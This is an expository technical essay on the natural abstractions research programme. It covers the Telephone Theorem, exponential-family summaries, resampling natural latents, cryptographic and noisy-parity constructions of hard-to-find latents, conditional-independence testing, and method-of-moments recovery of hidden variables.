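Wentworth went back to theory, and the Telephone Theorem was the result that excited him most. It implies that information survives a long chain only in quantities that are equal, or very nearly equal, from one layer to the next. He thought this would help with computation because finding such quantities "does not involve computing any high-dimensional integrals" (quoted by Jenner and colleagues). It involves solving equations, which he said was not easy in general but much more tractable.

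A program could look for a function f of one region, X, and a function g of another, Y, that minimise the average of (f(X) − g(Y))². It would have to hold the variance of each function at 1, since otherwise two equal constants would match perfectly. If f and g are weighted sums, this is canonical correlation analysis, a standard statistical method that runs in polynomial time. This method would miss the energy of two chunks of gas if its inputs were the molecules' velocities, because energy depends on the squares of the velocities. Someone who already knew some physics could add the squares to the inputs.

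Without such a hint, the program has to search a much larger space. Ten on–off variables allow 2¹⁰²⁴ different yes-or-no functions. The number hidden behind two scrambled screens also satisfies an equation of this kind exactly, but nobody can compute either side of it in practice.

Jenner and colleagues doubted that the theorem shows as much as Wentworth suggested. In an appendix to their review, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, they warn that writing the surviving information as f can suggest a short, interpretable quantity such as energy, although the theorem holds even if the chain preserves all the information. They also quote Wentworth citing the theorem as a reason to expect a "relatively low-dimensional summary", which they call a mistake.

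Their point also matters for computation. Calculating f from its definition, as a full set of probabilities for the original state, requires the integrals that Wentworth wanted to avoid, so the theorem reduces computation only if there is a shortcut to f. The theorem is proved, but the claim that it makes abstractions easier to compute is a conjecture, and it depends on how hard the equations are to solve in real systems.

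### The hope for a compact formula

A program that has found a good summary still needs a compact way to write down how the rest of the system behaves given that summary. Wentworth hoped to get one from a theorem that Bernard Koopman, Edwin Pitman and Georges Darmois proved independently in the 1930s.

To estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution, a statistician can replace a million measurements with two numbers, the sample's own mean and variance. The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem says that, for independent measurements, a summary whose size stays fixed as the data grow exists only if the distribution has the form

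P(x|θ) = h(x) exp(f(θ)·g(x)) / Z(θ).

Here g(x) lists the features of a measurement that matter (x and x² for a normal distribution), h(x) is a part that doesn't depend on the unknown θ, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding up g(x) over all the measurements gives the summary. Distributions of this form are called exponential families. The theorem needs some technical conditions, including one that the summary varies smoothly with the data, which prevents a single number from storing a million others by interleaving their digits.

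Wentworth generalised the theorem in 2021 to networks whose variables depend on one another, provided that each interacts directly with only a few others. If D numbers summarise everything the network reveals about θ, then all but a few variables must fit the exponential form. There are fewer than k²D exceptions if each variable has at most k parents, children and children's other parents in total. With k = 6 and a three-number summary, that is fewer than 108, however large the network. Jenner and colleagues later wrote a formal proof but left some technical conditions to be clarified.

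The gas example shows how the theorem might help. At temperature T, measured in units of energy, the probability of a microscopic state with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/T). The energy is a sum of contributions from single molecules and pairs of molecules, so the formula is short even though the number of states is enormous. If every abstraction worked like temperature, a program could store these local contributions and a few numbers instead of a giant table listing the probability of every state.

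In *Maxent and Abstractions* (2022), Wentworth gave two partial arguments that abstractions generally work this way. "Maxent" is short for maximum entropy. An exponential family is the maximum-entropy, or most spread-out, distribution that has given averages for its features.

One argument starts from the Telephone Theorem. Each step along a chain averages over possibilities, and averaging cannot lower entropy, so everything except the conserved quantities should end up as spread out as it can be. Wentworth had checked the result by computer on small systems but called the argument hand-wavy. The argument also covers information flow in only one direction, so it can't show that the features are sums of local contributions.

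The other argument used a procedure that repeatedly redraws parts of a system at random. Wentworth claimed that the system's state after many redraws, given its state at the start, still forms a sparse network. If only a few quantities survive the redrawing, the generalised theorem applies.

The claim about the sparse network depended on a proof that turned out to be wrong. By March 2023 Wentworth had told Jenner and colleagues about the error, and he put the chance that the claim itself was false at 80%. The error also undercut his 2022 claim that the two results together made abstractions roughly tractable to calculate, though still too slow to calculate for large models. The generalised theorem still stands, but nobody has shown that it applies to natural abstractions.

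Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had once pursued a similar idea, described Wentworth's technical ideas as oversold in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023). He argued that the theorem assumes most of what the programme wanted to explain. The theorem requires a short summary of the data, and a short latent does not guarantee that such a summary exists.

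The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is a standard example. Its centre is a single number, and measurements are independent once that number is known. Yet no summary much shorter than the full list of measurements keeps all their information about the centre. The median alone is a decent substitute, losing about as much information as discarding a fifth of the data would, so an approximate version of the theorem might still hold. Wentworth agreed that the gap was large and that he had been confusing the two kinds of summary.

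### Calculating latents by resampling

The programme kept using the redrawing procedure after the proof failed. The 2022 version starts from one complete state of a system, discards the value of one variable, and draws a new value from that variable's distribution given all the others. It then does the same to another variable, and so on. This is Gibbs sampling, which statisticians use to produce random samples, so they want the influence of the starting state to fade quickly. Wentworth was interested in what information about the starting state persists, because a fact can persist only if the other variables also contain it whenever the procedure redraws one.

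Suppose the system is a coin flip and a written record of it that is wrong 10% of the time. If the procedure redraws the flip and the record in turn, each based on the other, then after ten redraws the latest value matches the original record only 55% of the time. More copies make the information last longer. Suppose the system is instead a stick's length and 10,000 measurements of it, each accurate to about 1 mm. After 100 rounds of redrawing the length and then all the measurements, the average measurement has typically moved by only 0.14 mm.

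Noise eventually erases all information in a finite system, so the 2022 theorems dealt with infinitely many variables. Soares objected that they did not apply to concepts such as "window", because the world contains only finitely many windows. Wentworth conceded that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations.

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024), a post from the programme, gives a version with finite error bounds. It needs at least three parts, and it redraws each of them only once:

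1. Take a sample of all the parts, X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on.
2. For each part, draw a new value X′ᵢ from its distribution given the original values of all the other parts.
3. Use the whole collection of new values, X′, as the latent.

If the parts are three batches of 500 rolls of the same biased die, redrawing the first batch means estimating the bias from the other 1,000 rolls and simulating 500 new rolls with that bias. The new batch has roughly the same share of sixes, but its order is unrelated to the original. More generally, if a natural latent exists, each part contains the latent's value plus some noise of its own. Redrawing keeps the value and replaces the noise, so X′ reveals almost nothing about X except the latent.

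An early step in the proof is useful in its own right. Let ε_med be a latent's mediation error and ε_red its redundancy error in the stochastic sense. Then

I(X₁;X₃|X₂) ≤ I(Λ;X₃|X₂) + I(X₁;X₃|X₂,Λ) ≤ ε_red + ε_med.

The left side does not involve the latent, so if two parts still share a lot of information once a third is known, we can rule out a good natural latent without searching for one. For three single flips of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the left side is 0.044 bits. Any two of the flips share only 0.082 bits, so the errors of even the best latent add up to more than half of the shared information it has to explain.

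The main theorem shows that if another latent has small errors, the error of X′ is at most nine times one of those errors plus seven times the other. So if X′ has a large error, no very good latent exists. The post calls the constants unaesthetic and leaves the case of two parts open.

Its numerical check used 24 noisy measurements of one hidden number, with a standard deviation of 1 for the hidden number and 0.5 for the noise. The program's only input was the distribution of the measurements. The hidden number mediates perfectly and has a redundancy error of 2.139 bits. X′ did about as well, with a mediation error of 0.001 bits and a redundancy error of 2.131 bits. The post's bound implies that no latent in this system can have both errors below about 0.13 bits.

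The method passed the test, but the system had no good latent to find. One measurement carries only 1.16 bits about the hidden number, which is less than the redundancy error. Three batches of eight measurements would have been better parts, because they would have cut the hidden number's redundancy error to 0.78 bits.

**The computation needed for sampling** is the main limit on the method. For a normal distribution, a matrix formula gives all the conditional distributions. Redrawing a single variable in a sparse network also takes little computation if the values of its neighbours are known. But natural latents usually connect large, separate chunks with unobserved material in between, and nobody knows how to redraw such a chunk efficiently in the worst case. Suppose one part is a random colouring of a map and another records whether the colouring is valid. Redrawing the first part, given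 that the colouring is valid, means finding a valid colouring, and no known method does that efficiently for every map.

This difficulty is easy to miss in the die example because the person redrawing the rolls already knows the latent. They know that the die has a bias and that nothing else connects the batches. The output X′ is also long, at another 1,500 rolls, and someone would still have to notice that only the number of times each face came up matters.

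A reader asked how the method could find natural latents in Llama, a large language model. One of the post's authors replied that researchers would more likely find a candidate in the model by any available means, then check whether it satisfies the two conditions. The resampling method would help mainly in ruling out a better latent. The author had earlier thought this was the central use case, but now called it "a somewhat atypical use case". This is a retreat from the 2021 plan, since researchers would now use the theory to check candidates found by some other method. The author also said that how to check candidates in a complex model was a big open question.

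### The shortage of experiments

Jenner and colleagues worried that the project had produced no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced it. Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, and in April, September and December 2021 he had sounded optimistic about running tests soon. Jenner and colleagues also thought that researchers who study the insides of neural networks were already making progress on the same question without the theory.

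Wentworth replied that he ran experiments to help him find the right theory, not to build a defensible case for other people. The details he was still unsure of also made it hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing. That is a fair reason to delay a decisive test, but outsiders have little evidence to assess because he did not write up the experiments he had run.

The appendix to the review quotes Wentworth's brief 2022 account of two attempts. He and Jeffery Andrade each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours, and it "basically did not work". Wentworth also looked for "local" abstractions, a term the account does not define, in a neural network that generates images, and reported that this worked quite well. The failure is perhaps more informative, because the Game of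 Life is close to an ideal input for the planned tool. Its rules are simple and fully known, and it has familiar large-scale objects such as gliders, which move across the grid.

The appendix also proposes an experiment on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. A researcher would first train a model of the images' distribution, then start with a latent that copies the whole image and gradually shrink it, while keeping the pixels independent of one another given the latent. Ideally, only the digit and the handwriting style would remain. The appendix describes serious expected problems, including the need to satisfy 784 independence conditions, one for each pixel. Using pixels as the parts is also a problem, because neighbouring pixels lie along the same pen stroke. A latent that makes them independent has to record where the stroke runs, which is most of the image.

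### Where the computational work stands

Wentworth's 2025 update to *The Plan*, his yearly statement of research priorities, calls natural latents a major foothold but says that the programme's main focus has moved on. Several of the problems it lists as open are computational. Natural latents specify which information has to pass between parts of a system, but much less about how to represent it. The programme has no general way to work out high-level laws, such as the gas laws, efficiently from low-level ones. Nor does anyone in the programme know how to sample the details of a small region given the high-level summary. That would first require a realistic sample of the region's boundary, which they don't know how to produce. The resampling method of 2024 assumes a similar ability.

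The update also describes a different route that starts from trained networks. Researchers would train networks of several designs on images or video of the physical world, look for structures that recur inside them, and infer the world's abstractions from those structures. Training would do the computing that the 2021 tool was supposed to do. This would work only if training finds the abstractions and researchers can recognise them inside the network. Wentworth says the programme understands this route less well than the other.

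Harwood and Gillen have searched for deterministic latents in much smaller systems, whose parts have only two or three states each. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* shows that any latent calculated from the two parts together has redundancy errors of at most H(X₂|X₁) and H(X₁|X₂). When the parts nearly determine each other, both bounds are small, so a search can ignore redundancy and look only for good mediation.

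A deterministic latent sorts the joint states of the two parts into groups. Checking every possible grouping quickly becomes impractical as the parts get larger. Two parts with three states each have nine joint states and 21,147 possible groupings. Two parts with five states each have 25 joint states and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ groupings. The proof of August 2026 doesn't show which grouping to choose.

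## Can a summary exist that no efficient learner can find?

Jenner, Lang and Chan used the one-way permutation, the scrambling behind the two secret screens, to object that the programme's theorems leave out how information is represented. If one mind used a number as a concept and another used its scrambled version, the two concepts would be equivalent under the theorems, but only the first mind could understand the other's concept. The three researchers also pointed out that we can't use information theory alone to express the hope that people could recognise an AI system's concepts and translate them without much trouble.

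Wentworth agreed completely. He replied that this problem had been his main work for the past month and that he had ignored representation in his earlier results.

In both constructions below, the latent is a single bit that a short, fast program can read from either part, but the program is hard to find. A defender of the theorems therefore can't object that nobody can compute the latent and that it was never much of a summary. Both constructions are illustrations built from standard cryptography and learning theory, not models of anything in nature.

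### One bit, encrypted twice

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Secure schemes mix in fresh random numbers each time, so encrypting the same message twice gives two different ciphertexts. Without this randomness, an eavesdropper could encrypt "yes" and "no" with the public key and see which result matched the intercepted ciphertext.

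Suppose someone flips a coin and encrypts the result, B, twice under the same public key. The parts are the two ciphertexts, C₁ and C₂. If the scheme never decrypts wrongly, each ciphertext corresponds to only one value of B, so redundancy holds exactly. Mediation also holds exactly, because once B is fixed, each ciphertext depends only on its own independent random numbers. B is therefore an exact natural latent, and the ciphertexts share exactly one bit of information.

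No efficient observer without the private key can detect that shared bit. The standard definition of security, which Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced in 1982, requires that no efficient method can guess an encrypted bit noticeably better than chance. Suppose an efficient test reported a match for 60% of ciphertext pairs that encrypt the same coin flip and 50% of pairs that encrypt two separate flips. Separate flips agree half the time, so the test must report a match for only 40% of the pairs whose bits differ. An eavesdropper could then encrypt her own coin flip and run the test on that ciphertext and the one she wanted to read. If the test reported a match, she would guess her own bit, and otherwise the opposite one. She would be right 60% of the time, which secure encryption rules out.

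More data would not help, because anyone with the public key can already produce as many such pairs as they like. The public key also determines the entire probability distribution, so an observer can know the distribution exactly and still be unable to compute its natural latent. Someone with the private key has the same distribution in a different form and can compute the latent in a fraction of a second.

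The translation theorem still applies. Suppose Alice holds the private key and uses B as her latent, while Bob has only the public key and uses a copy of C₁. They make the same predictions, both latents mediate, and Alice's is natural, so some function maps Bob's latent to hers. That function is decryption, which Bob can't carry out unless Alice gives him the private key.

### A lamp with hidden wiring

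Electricians often wire a stairwell light to several switches so that flipping any one of them turns the light on or off. The light then shows the switches' parity, meaning whether the number that are up is odd or even.

Imagine two identical panels, each with n switches and a lamp. Hidden wiring connects some of the switches to the lamp, and it is the same on both panels. A string s of n bits describes it, with a 1 for each connected switch. Every day someone sets all the switches on both panels at random. A hidden master switch, L, is also set at random each day, and when it is up it reverses both lamps. If a is the string of switch positions on a panel, its lamp shows the parity of a with s, XORed with L. (XOR gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match.)

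For a fixed wiring, L is an exact natural latent of the two panels. Anyone who knows the wiring can work out L from either panel, and the panels are independent given L. To someone who doesn't know the wiring, each lamp seems to be on at random half the time.

Comparing the lamps removes L, because the master switch reverses both or neither. Suppose each panel has four switches, and the first, third and fourth are connected. One day the first two switches are up on one panel, the second and third are up on the other, and the master switch is up. Both lamps are off. The panels' settings differ only at the first and third switches, and the lamps agree, so the observer learns that either both are connected or neither is.

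Each day gives one such linear equation about s. With n = 100, the observer needs about 102 days on average to collect 100 independent equations. Gaussian elimination, which solves simultaneous equations by adding them together to cancel unknowns, then finds the wiring in about a million steps. Trying every possible wiring would take up to 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) notes that a number of examples proportional to n is enough for Gaussian elimination.

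### What a few errors do

Suppose the observer misreads each lamp 1% of the time, independently. Someone who knows the wiring can still infer L from one panel with 99% accuracy, which leaves a redundancy error of 0.08 bits. Mediation holds exactly, and the panels share 0.86 bits, so L is still a good approximate natural latent.

An equation is now false whenever the observer misreads exactly one of the two lamps being compared, which happens 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98% of the time. Gaussian elimination can't handle these errors because it repeatedly adds equations together, so one false equation can make the whole answer wrong. Finding s is now the problem known as learning parity with noise, or LPN.

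Somewhat more than 116 comparisons are still usually enough to leave only one wiring that fits well, because each comparison provides up to 0.86 bits about the wiring, but finding that wiring is difficult. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) gives the guarantee for brute force, which needs a number of examples proportional to n but takes time proportional to n2ⁿ.

For n = 100, the observer can easily get around the errors by solving one batch of 100 comparisons after another. Each batch has a 13% chance of containing no errors, so the observer can expect to succeed after about seven. The observer can check each answer against fresh comparisons, since the true wiring fits 98% of them and a wrong one fits only about half. But this method soon becomes impractical as n grows. With 1,000 switches, about one batch in 480 million is free of errors, and with 10,000 switches it is one in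 10⁸⁷.

Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman introduced the best-known faster method in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. It finds examples that match on a block of digits and XORs them to cancel the block, then repeats this with the next block. Each XOR also combines the examples' errors, so the method needs a very large number of examples. For any fixed error rate below a half, its running time and number of examples are both 2 raised to a power proportional to n/log n. A later method by Vadim Lyubashevsky needs only slightly more than n examples but takes longer.

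### How safe is the assumption of hardness?

Nobody has proved that LPN is hard. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the usual assumption that no polynomial-time method, even a randomized one, can recover a random s with constant probability once n is large. Under this assumption, the paper proves that some other hidden algebraic structures can't be learned efficiently from samples alone.

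The main evidence that LPN is hard is that decades of attempts to solve it efficiently have failed. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) also cites a proof that any statistical-query learner, which uses only averages over the data, needs exponential time. This proof is limited evidence because these learners also fail on parities without errors, which Gaussian elimination solves easily. Another approach is to show that a method for solving random cases of LPN could also be used to solve the hardest cases of some related problem. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) works towards a result of this kind for low error rates.

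The encrypted-bit construction depends on which encryption scheme it uses. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement in December that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, so the construction should use one of those. The main ones are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic had published four papers on lattices a few days earlier. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a review panel found nothing in them that would help an ordinary computer break such encryption. One paper describes a new quantum attack, but it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations.

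Both constructions would fail if P = NP, which would mean that every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A private key and a wiring diagram are both solutions that are quick to check. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it by a point when they proved a related conjecture in algebra. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, takes time exponential in n. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a paper by Anthropic, gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. That may still be far from polynomial time, so it breaks neither construction, but many researchers had relied on the hypothesis.

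If the assumptions hold, the answers to the four questions are:

| | Encrypted bit | Lamps, no errors | Lamps, 1% errors, large n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the summary exist? | Yes | Yes | Yes, approximately |
| Can anyone compute it efficiently from the known distribution? | Not from the public key | Yes | Yes |
| Can an efficient learner find it from samples? | No | Yes | No |
| Does gradient descent learn it? | No | Usually not, if many switches are connected | No |

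In the lamp example, anyone who knows the distribution knows the wiring, and the rest is easy. If every efficient learner fails, gradient descent fails too, because a training run of reasonable length is itself an efficient method. Gradient descent also struggles with long parities even when the data has no errors.

### Are these cases artificial?

Both constructions are contrived, and a defender of the hypothesis could reply that the world contains few systems like them. But being man-made doesn't exclude them. Jenner and colleagues explain that the hypothesis is meant to cover human inventions, so cars are probably natural abstractions, just as trees are. Encryption is also common. Martin reports that one post-quantum standard now protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large internet company. Few everyday concepts, however, depend on reading other people's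 encrypted messages. The hypothesis could survive many hidden latents like these if those people care about are easy to find.

Locality, Wentworth's reason for preferring some divisions of the world to others, doesn't exclude the encrypted bit, because the two ciphertexts can sit on separate computers in separate cities. Redescribing the inside of a part leaves the shared information unchanged, but some redescriptions, such as applying a one-way permutation to one part, make that information impossible to use in practice.

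Locality helps if it means that each relationship involves only a few things. If only three of the 100 switches are connected, there are 161,700 possible wirings, and a program can try them all, even with errors in the data. But a long chain of local interactions can produce a relationship among many things. In the stairwell light, for example, each switch affects only the wires attached to it, yet the lamp depends on every switch in the circuit.

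A better reply is that real learners can experiment. An observer who can set the switches can make the two panels differ at only one switch. The lamps then differ if that switch is connected and match if it isn't, apart from reading errors. Repeating this five times for each of 100 switches and taking the majority result finds the whole wiring with about 99% probability, in 500 trials. The effort grows only slightly faster than n, so the noisy lamps are easy for a learner that can act. They remain hard for one that only watches, such as a network trained on a fixed set of recordings. Experiments don't help with the encrypted bit, because secure encryption stays secure even if the eavesdropper can encrypt anything she likes.

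Some natural systems also look random to any practical observer. Suppose a gas starts on the left side of a box and spreads out. In the idealised model of bouncing balls, its exact final state still determines where it began, yet every feasible measurement looks the same as for a gas that began on the right. This resembles encryption, but the main obstacle is precision, whereas a one-way permutation is hard to invert even for an observer who has every digit of its output. Someone who had the exact positions and velocities of the balls could reverse every velocity and simulate the gas backwards in about as many steps as the original simulation took. Each collision roughly doubles any error, so the measurements would need about one extra binary digit of precision per collision.

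Proteins are a more encouraging case. A protein's sequence of amino acids largely determines its folded shape, but for about fifty years biologists had no reliable way to compute the shape from the sequence. In simplified models, finding the best fold of an arbitrary sequence is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method would prove P = NP. Yet in 2020 the neural network AlphaFold accurately predicted the shapes of many natural proteins. Natural proteins are probably easier to predict than arbitrary sequences because evolution favours proteins that fold quickly and reliably, and because related proteins provide clues to one another's shapes.

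Examples like this can't show how rare hidden latents are. An observer who can't detect a connection will mistake it for noise, so every known natural abstraction is one that somebody managed to find. A world full of undetectable latents would look the same to us as a world with none. Latents that nobody can detect also do little to weaken the hypothesis, because minds that all miss the same latent don't disagree about it. Convergence fails only when one mind finds a latent and another doesn't. This could happen if one of them has a key, more computing time or the ability to experiment, or if it just thinks to compare the lamps.

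A recent theorem seems at first to support the view that hard cases are artificial. *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (Akbari and Harrison-Trainor, 2025) studies sets of yes-or-no rules for which a modest number of examples contains enough information to choose a good rule, but no computer program can always choose one. An earlier example of such a set relies on a numbering of all the formulas and proofs of arithmetic. Each rule gives the answer yes for just two numbers, one for a formula and one for a proof of it. A program given the formula may have to decide whether any proof exists, and no program can do that for every formula. The example seems unnatural because it depends on how the formulas are numbered.

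Akbari and Harrison-Trainor made this intuition precise with oracles, imaginary devices that instantly answer questions no program can. They reasoned that a fact about a natural problem should stay true if every computer involved has access to the same oracle. The numbered proofs fail this test, because an oracle that recognises provable formulas makes the rules learnable. Their main theorem is that some program can learn a set of rules if the set is natural in this sense, a program can list the rules, and a modest number of examples is enough in principle. They also found natural sets that no program can learn, but no program can list the rules in these sets either, and they are unlikely to be of practical interest.

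This has little bearing on natural latents. "Natural" here is a property of mathematical definitions, not of the physical world, and means roughly that nothing depends on an arbitrary numbering. The theorem also puts no limit on running time, so a program that tries all 2¹⁰⁰ wirings of a 100-switch panel counts as a successful learner. The same approach would be hard to extend to efficient learning. P equals NP relative to some oracles but not others, and there are always more powerful oracles of both kinds, so questions about running time need not have the stable answer that this definition of "natural" requires.

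## When can a summary be learned efficiently from finite data?

Vanessa Kosoy, who directs AI research at the organisation ALTER, asked for more learning theory in a comment on the 2023 critique, arguing that a claim about what all minds learn calls for a study of learning itself. Kosoy also conjectured that two agents with similar information about the same universe will come to similar beliefs. They might not share the same concepts, though, because agents can organise similar beliefs differently. Kosoy expects any shared organisation to come from efficiency, since agents probably need a particular kind of compact representation to learn well.

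Ordinary learners can't all share a summary unless they can find it from a realistic amount of data. Showing that minds can learn a summary efficiently would not, however, prove that they all use it.

### Testing for mediation

The translation theorem assumes a predictive distribution that real observers have to estimate. They also need a way to check whether a candidate latent mediates. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no general check exists when the latent is a continuous quantity such as temperature.

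Suppose a statistician tests whether X and Y are independent given Z, and requires at most 5% false alarms whatever the distribution. If Z is continuous, the test will also detect real dependence at most 5% of the time, however strong the dependence and however large the sample. This is no better than ignoring the data and raising the alarm at random 5% of the time.

For example, let X and Y be the same coin flip, and let Z be an unrelated random number between 0 and 1. X and Y are then dependent given Z. Now suppose X and Y both equal the thousandth binary digit of Z. They still always match, but Z determines both, so they are independent given Z. A test that reports dependence in the first case must not report it in the second, nor when the relevant digit is the two-thousandth or X and Y depend on Z in some other intricate way. Tolerating small errors in mediation doesn't help, because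 the mediation error is a full bit in the first case and zero in the second.

Ordinary independence is easier to test. The statistician can shuffle the values of Y and check whether the original pairing shows a stronger relationship than the shuffled ones. If Z takes only a few values, the same test works within each value of Z, so the theorem doesn't apply to a latent like the identity of a coin.

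For a continuous latent Z, the statistician needs an assumption, usually that X and Y depend on Z fairly smoothly. Shah and Peters propose predicting X from Z and Y from Z by regression, then checking whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. This gives about the right rate of false alarms in large samples if the product of the regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of observations. With 10,000 observations, and X and Y scaled to a variance of 1, that means mean squared errors well below 0.01 in each regression. The test misses any dependence that leaves the prediction errors uncorrelated.

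Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for temperature, since the energy of a chunk of gas barely depends on the thousandth digit of its temperature. But this assumption comes from the learner, not the data, and a learner with different assumptions could accept a different latent.

### Observers who almost agree

Researchers in the programme hoped to show that observers with slightly different distributions would have only slightly different natural latents, but in 2024 they found that this is false if the disagreement is measured by KL divergence.

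The counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* is a channel that carries a million bits from X₁ to X₂. X₂ is a copy of X₁ if the channel works, and a million unrelated random bits if it is broken. Alice gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵, to the channel being broken, and Bob gives the same probability to it working. The KL divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction. Alice's natural latent is the whole message, and Bob's is empty. Each latent has an error of about a billionth of a bit under its owner's distribution, yet the two differ by a million bits. In general, the gap between the latents can grow exponentially with the divergence while both errors stay tiny.

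These distributions are close only relative to the length of the message. Each matching bit doubles the odds that the channel works, so Bob goes from near-certainty that it is broken to even odds after 50 matching bits, and to odds of about a million to one that it works after 70. If Alice and Bob watched the same channel, they would agree almost at once. The counterexample is a bigger problem for observers who have seen different data, or who disagree about something that has not happened yet.

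Large latents can also cause trouble when the distributions are close. Suppose Bob thinks the channel works 99% of the time and scrambles the whole message otherwise, and Alice's beliefs stay the same. Their distributions are now less than half a bit apart in either direction. But under Bob's distribution, someone who sees X₂ still has about 10,000 bits of uncertainty about X₁ on average. That is only 1% of the message, so Bob would still find the message a good summary, but its error is no longer small in bits.

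The post offers a partial repair based on resampling. In the original example, Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits, but the two observers agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the channel. The general version of this bound gets worse as the number of variables grows, and the post calls it mediocre. A follow-up, *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, shows that if a latent stays natural when the weights in a mixture of distributions change, it is also natural under each distribution in the mixture. Its example is a weighted average of several models of share prices. If one of the models returns random prices, no latent for market conditions will stay natural when that model's weight increases.

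A commenter suggested that a realistic observer would keep a separate latent for each hypothesis, as people do with rival theories, and assign probabilities to the hypotheses. This works well for the channel, because Alice and Bob would then have the same two latents and disagree only about which one applies.

### Recovering a hidden coin from three flips

Despite these limits, a learner can provably recover some hidden variables from a modest amount of data. The usual method, expectation–maximization, guesses the hidden values, adjusts the model to fit the guesses, and repeats, but it can get stuck on a poor answer. *A Method of Moments for Mixture Models and Hidden Markov Models* (Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade, 2012) gives a method that needs no guesses. It applies when the hidden variable has a finite number of states and at least three "views", which are observations that are independent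 of one another given the state.

The drawer with two coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, makes a good example. Someone takes a coin at random, flips it three times, puts it back and repeats. The learner sees the flips but doesn't know either coin's bias or how often each coin comes up. In the long run, the trios of flips have these frequencies:

| First and second flips | All trios | Trios with heads on the third flip |
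|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.41 | 0.365 |
| Heads, tails | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Tails, heads | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Tails, tails | 0.41 | 0.045 |

The first column of numbers forms a 2 × 2 matrix P, with rows (0.41, 0.09) and (0.09, 0.41), and the second forms a matrix T, with rows (0.365, 0.045) and (0.045, 0.045). Each matrix is the sum of two parts, one from each coin. Keeping only the trios with heads on the third flip multiplies the heads-heavy coin's part by 0.9 and the other coin's part by 0.1, and changes nothing else. The learner can isolate these two multipliers by multiplying T by the inverse of P, which gives a matrix with rows (0.91, −0.09) and (0.09, 0.09).

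A matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches certain directions. Here they solve z² − z + 0.09 = 0, so they are 0.9 and 0.1, the two coins' chances of heads. Since half of all flips land heads, each coin must be chosen half the time. The learner now has the whole model without having seen which coin was flipped.

Two flips per coin would not be enough. Suppose the drawer instead contained a two-headed coin, drawn 39% of the time, and a coin that lands heads 18% of the time. The frequencies of pairs would be the same as before, but a third flip would distinguish the two drawers, because three heads in a row would occur 39.4% of the time instead of 36.5%.

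This matters for translation between observers. With two parts, Alice needs redundancy because Bob might use a copy of X₁ as his latent. With three flips, a copy of the first flip no longer mediates, because the other two still depend on each other. If Alice and Bob both look for a two-state latent that makes all three flips independent, they must find the same two coins, even though a single flip doesn't reveal which coin it was, and they must agree on the probability of each coin given any set of flips. This guarantee requires limiting the number of states, because with four states Bob could still use a copy of two flips as his latent.

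### How these conditions compare with mediation and redundancy

The three-view method requires mediation, but instead of redundancy it requires only a much weaker rank condition, which is that no state's average observations are a weighted mixture of the other states' averages. For two coins, this just means their biases differ. Every state must also have nonzero probability.

Exact redundancy implies the rank condition if the learner records how often each observation occurs. When every part reveals the state, two states never produce the same observation, so no state's distribution of observations can be a mixture of the others'. An exact natural latent with finitely many states over three parts therefore meets the method's conditions.

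Redundancy is much harder to satisfy when observations are noisy. In *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026), one example is a fair bit and a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. The two share 0.531 bits, but the simplest latent that makes them independent contains 0.873 bits. A second post in the series, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), proves an identity for any latent over two parts:

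I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

The left side is the total redundancy error in the stochastic sense, and the last term is the mediation error. For the noisy copy, a latent with no mediation error must have a total redundancy error of at least 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits. The post also works out the best possible trade-off for two normally distributed measurements. When they are nearly but not exactly identical, at least one of the latent's errors must be at least about 0.2 bits. The rank condition has no such minimum error, and the noise only increases the number of samples the learner needs.

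That number can become enormous. Anandkumar and colleagues proved that their method succeeds with probability 1 − δ if the number of trios is at least a constant times

k⁷ ln(1/δ) / (σ(M)⁶ σ(P)⁴ δ²).

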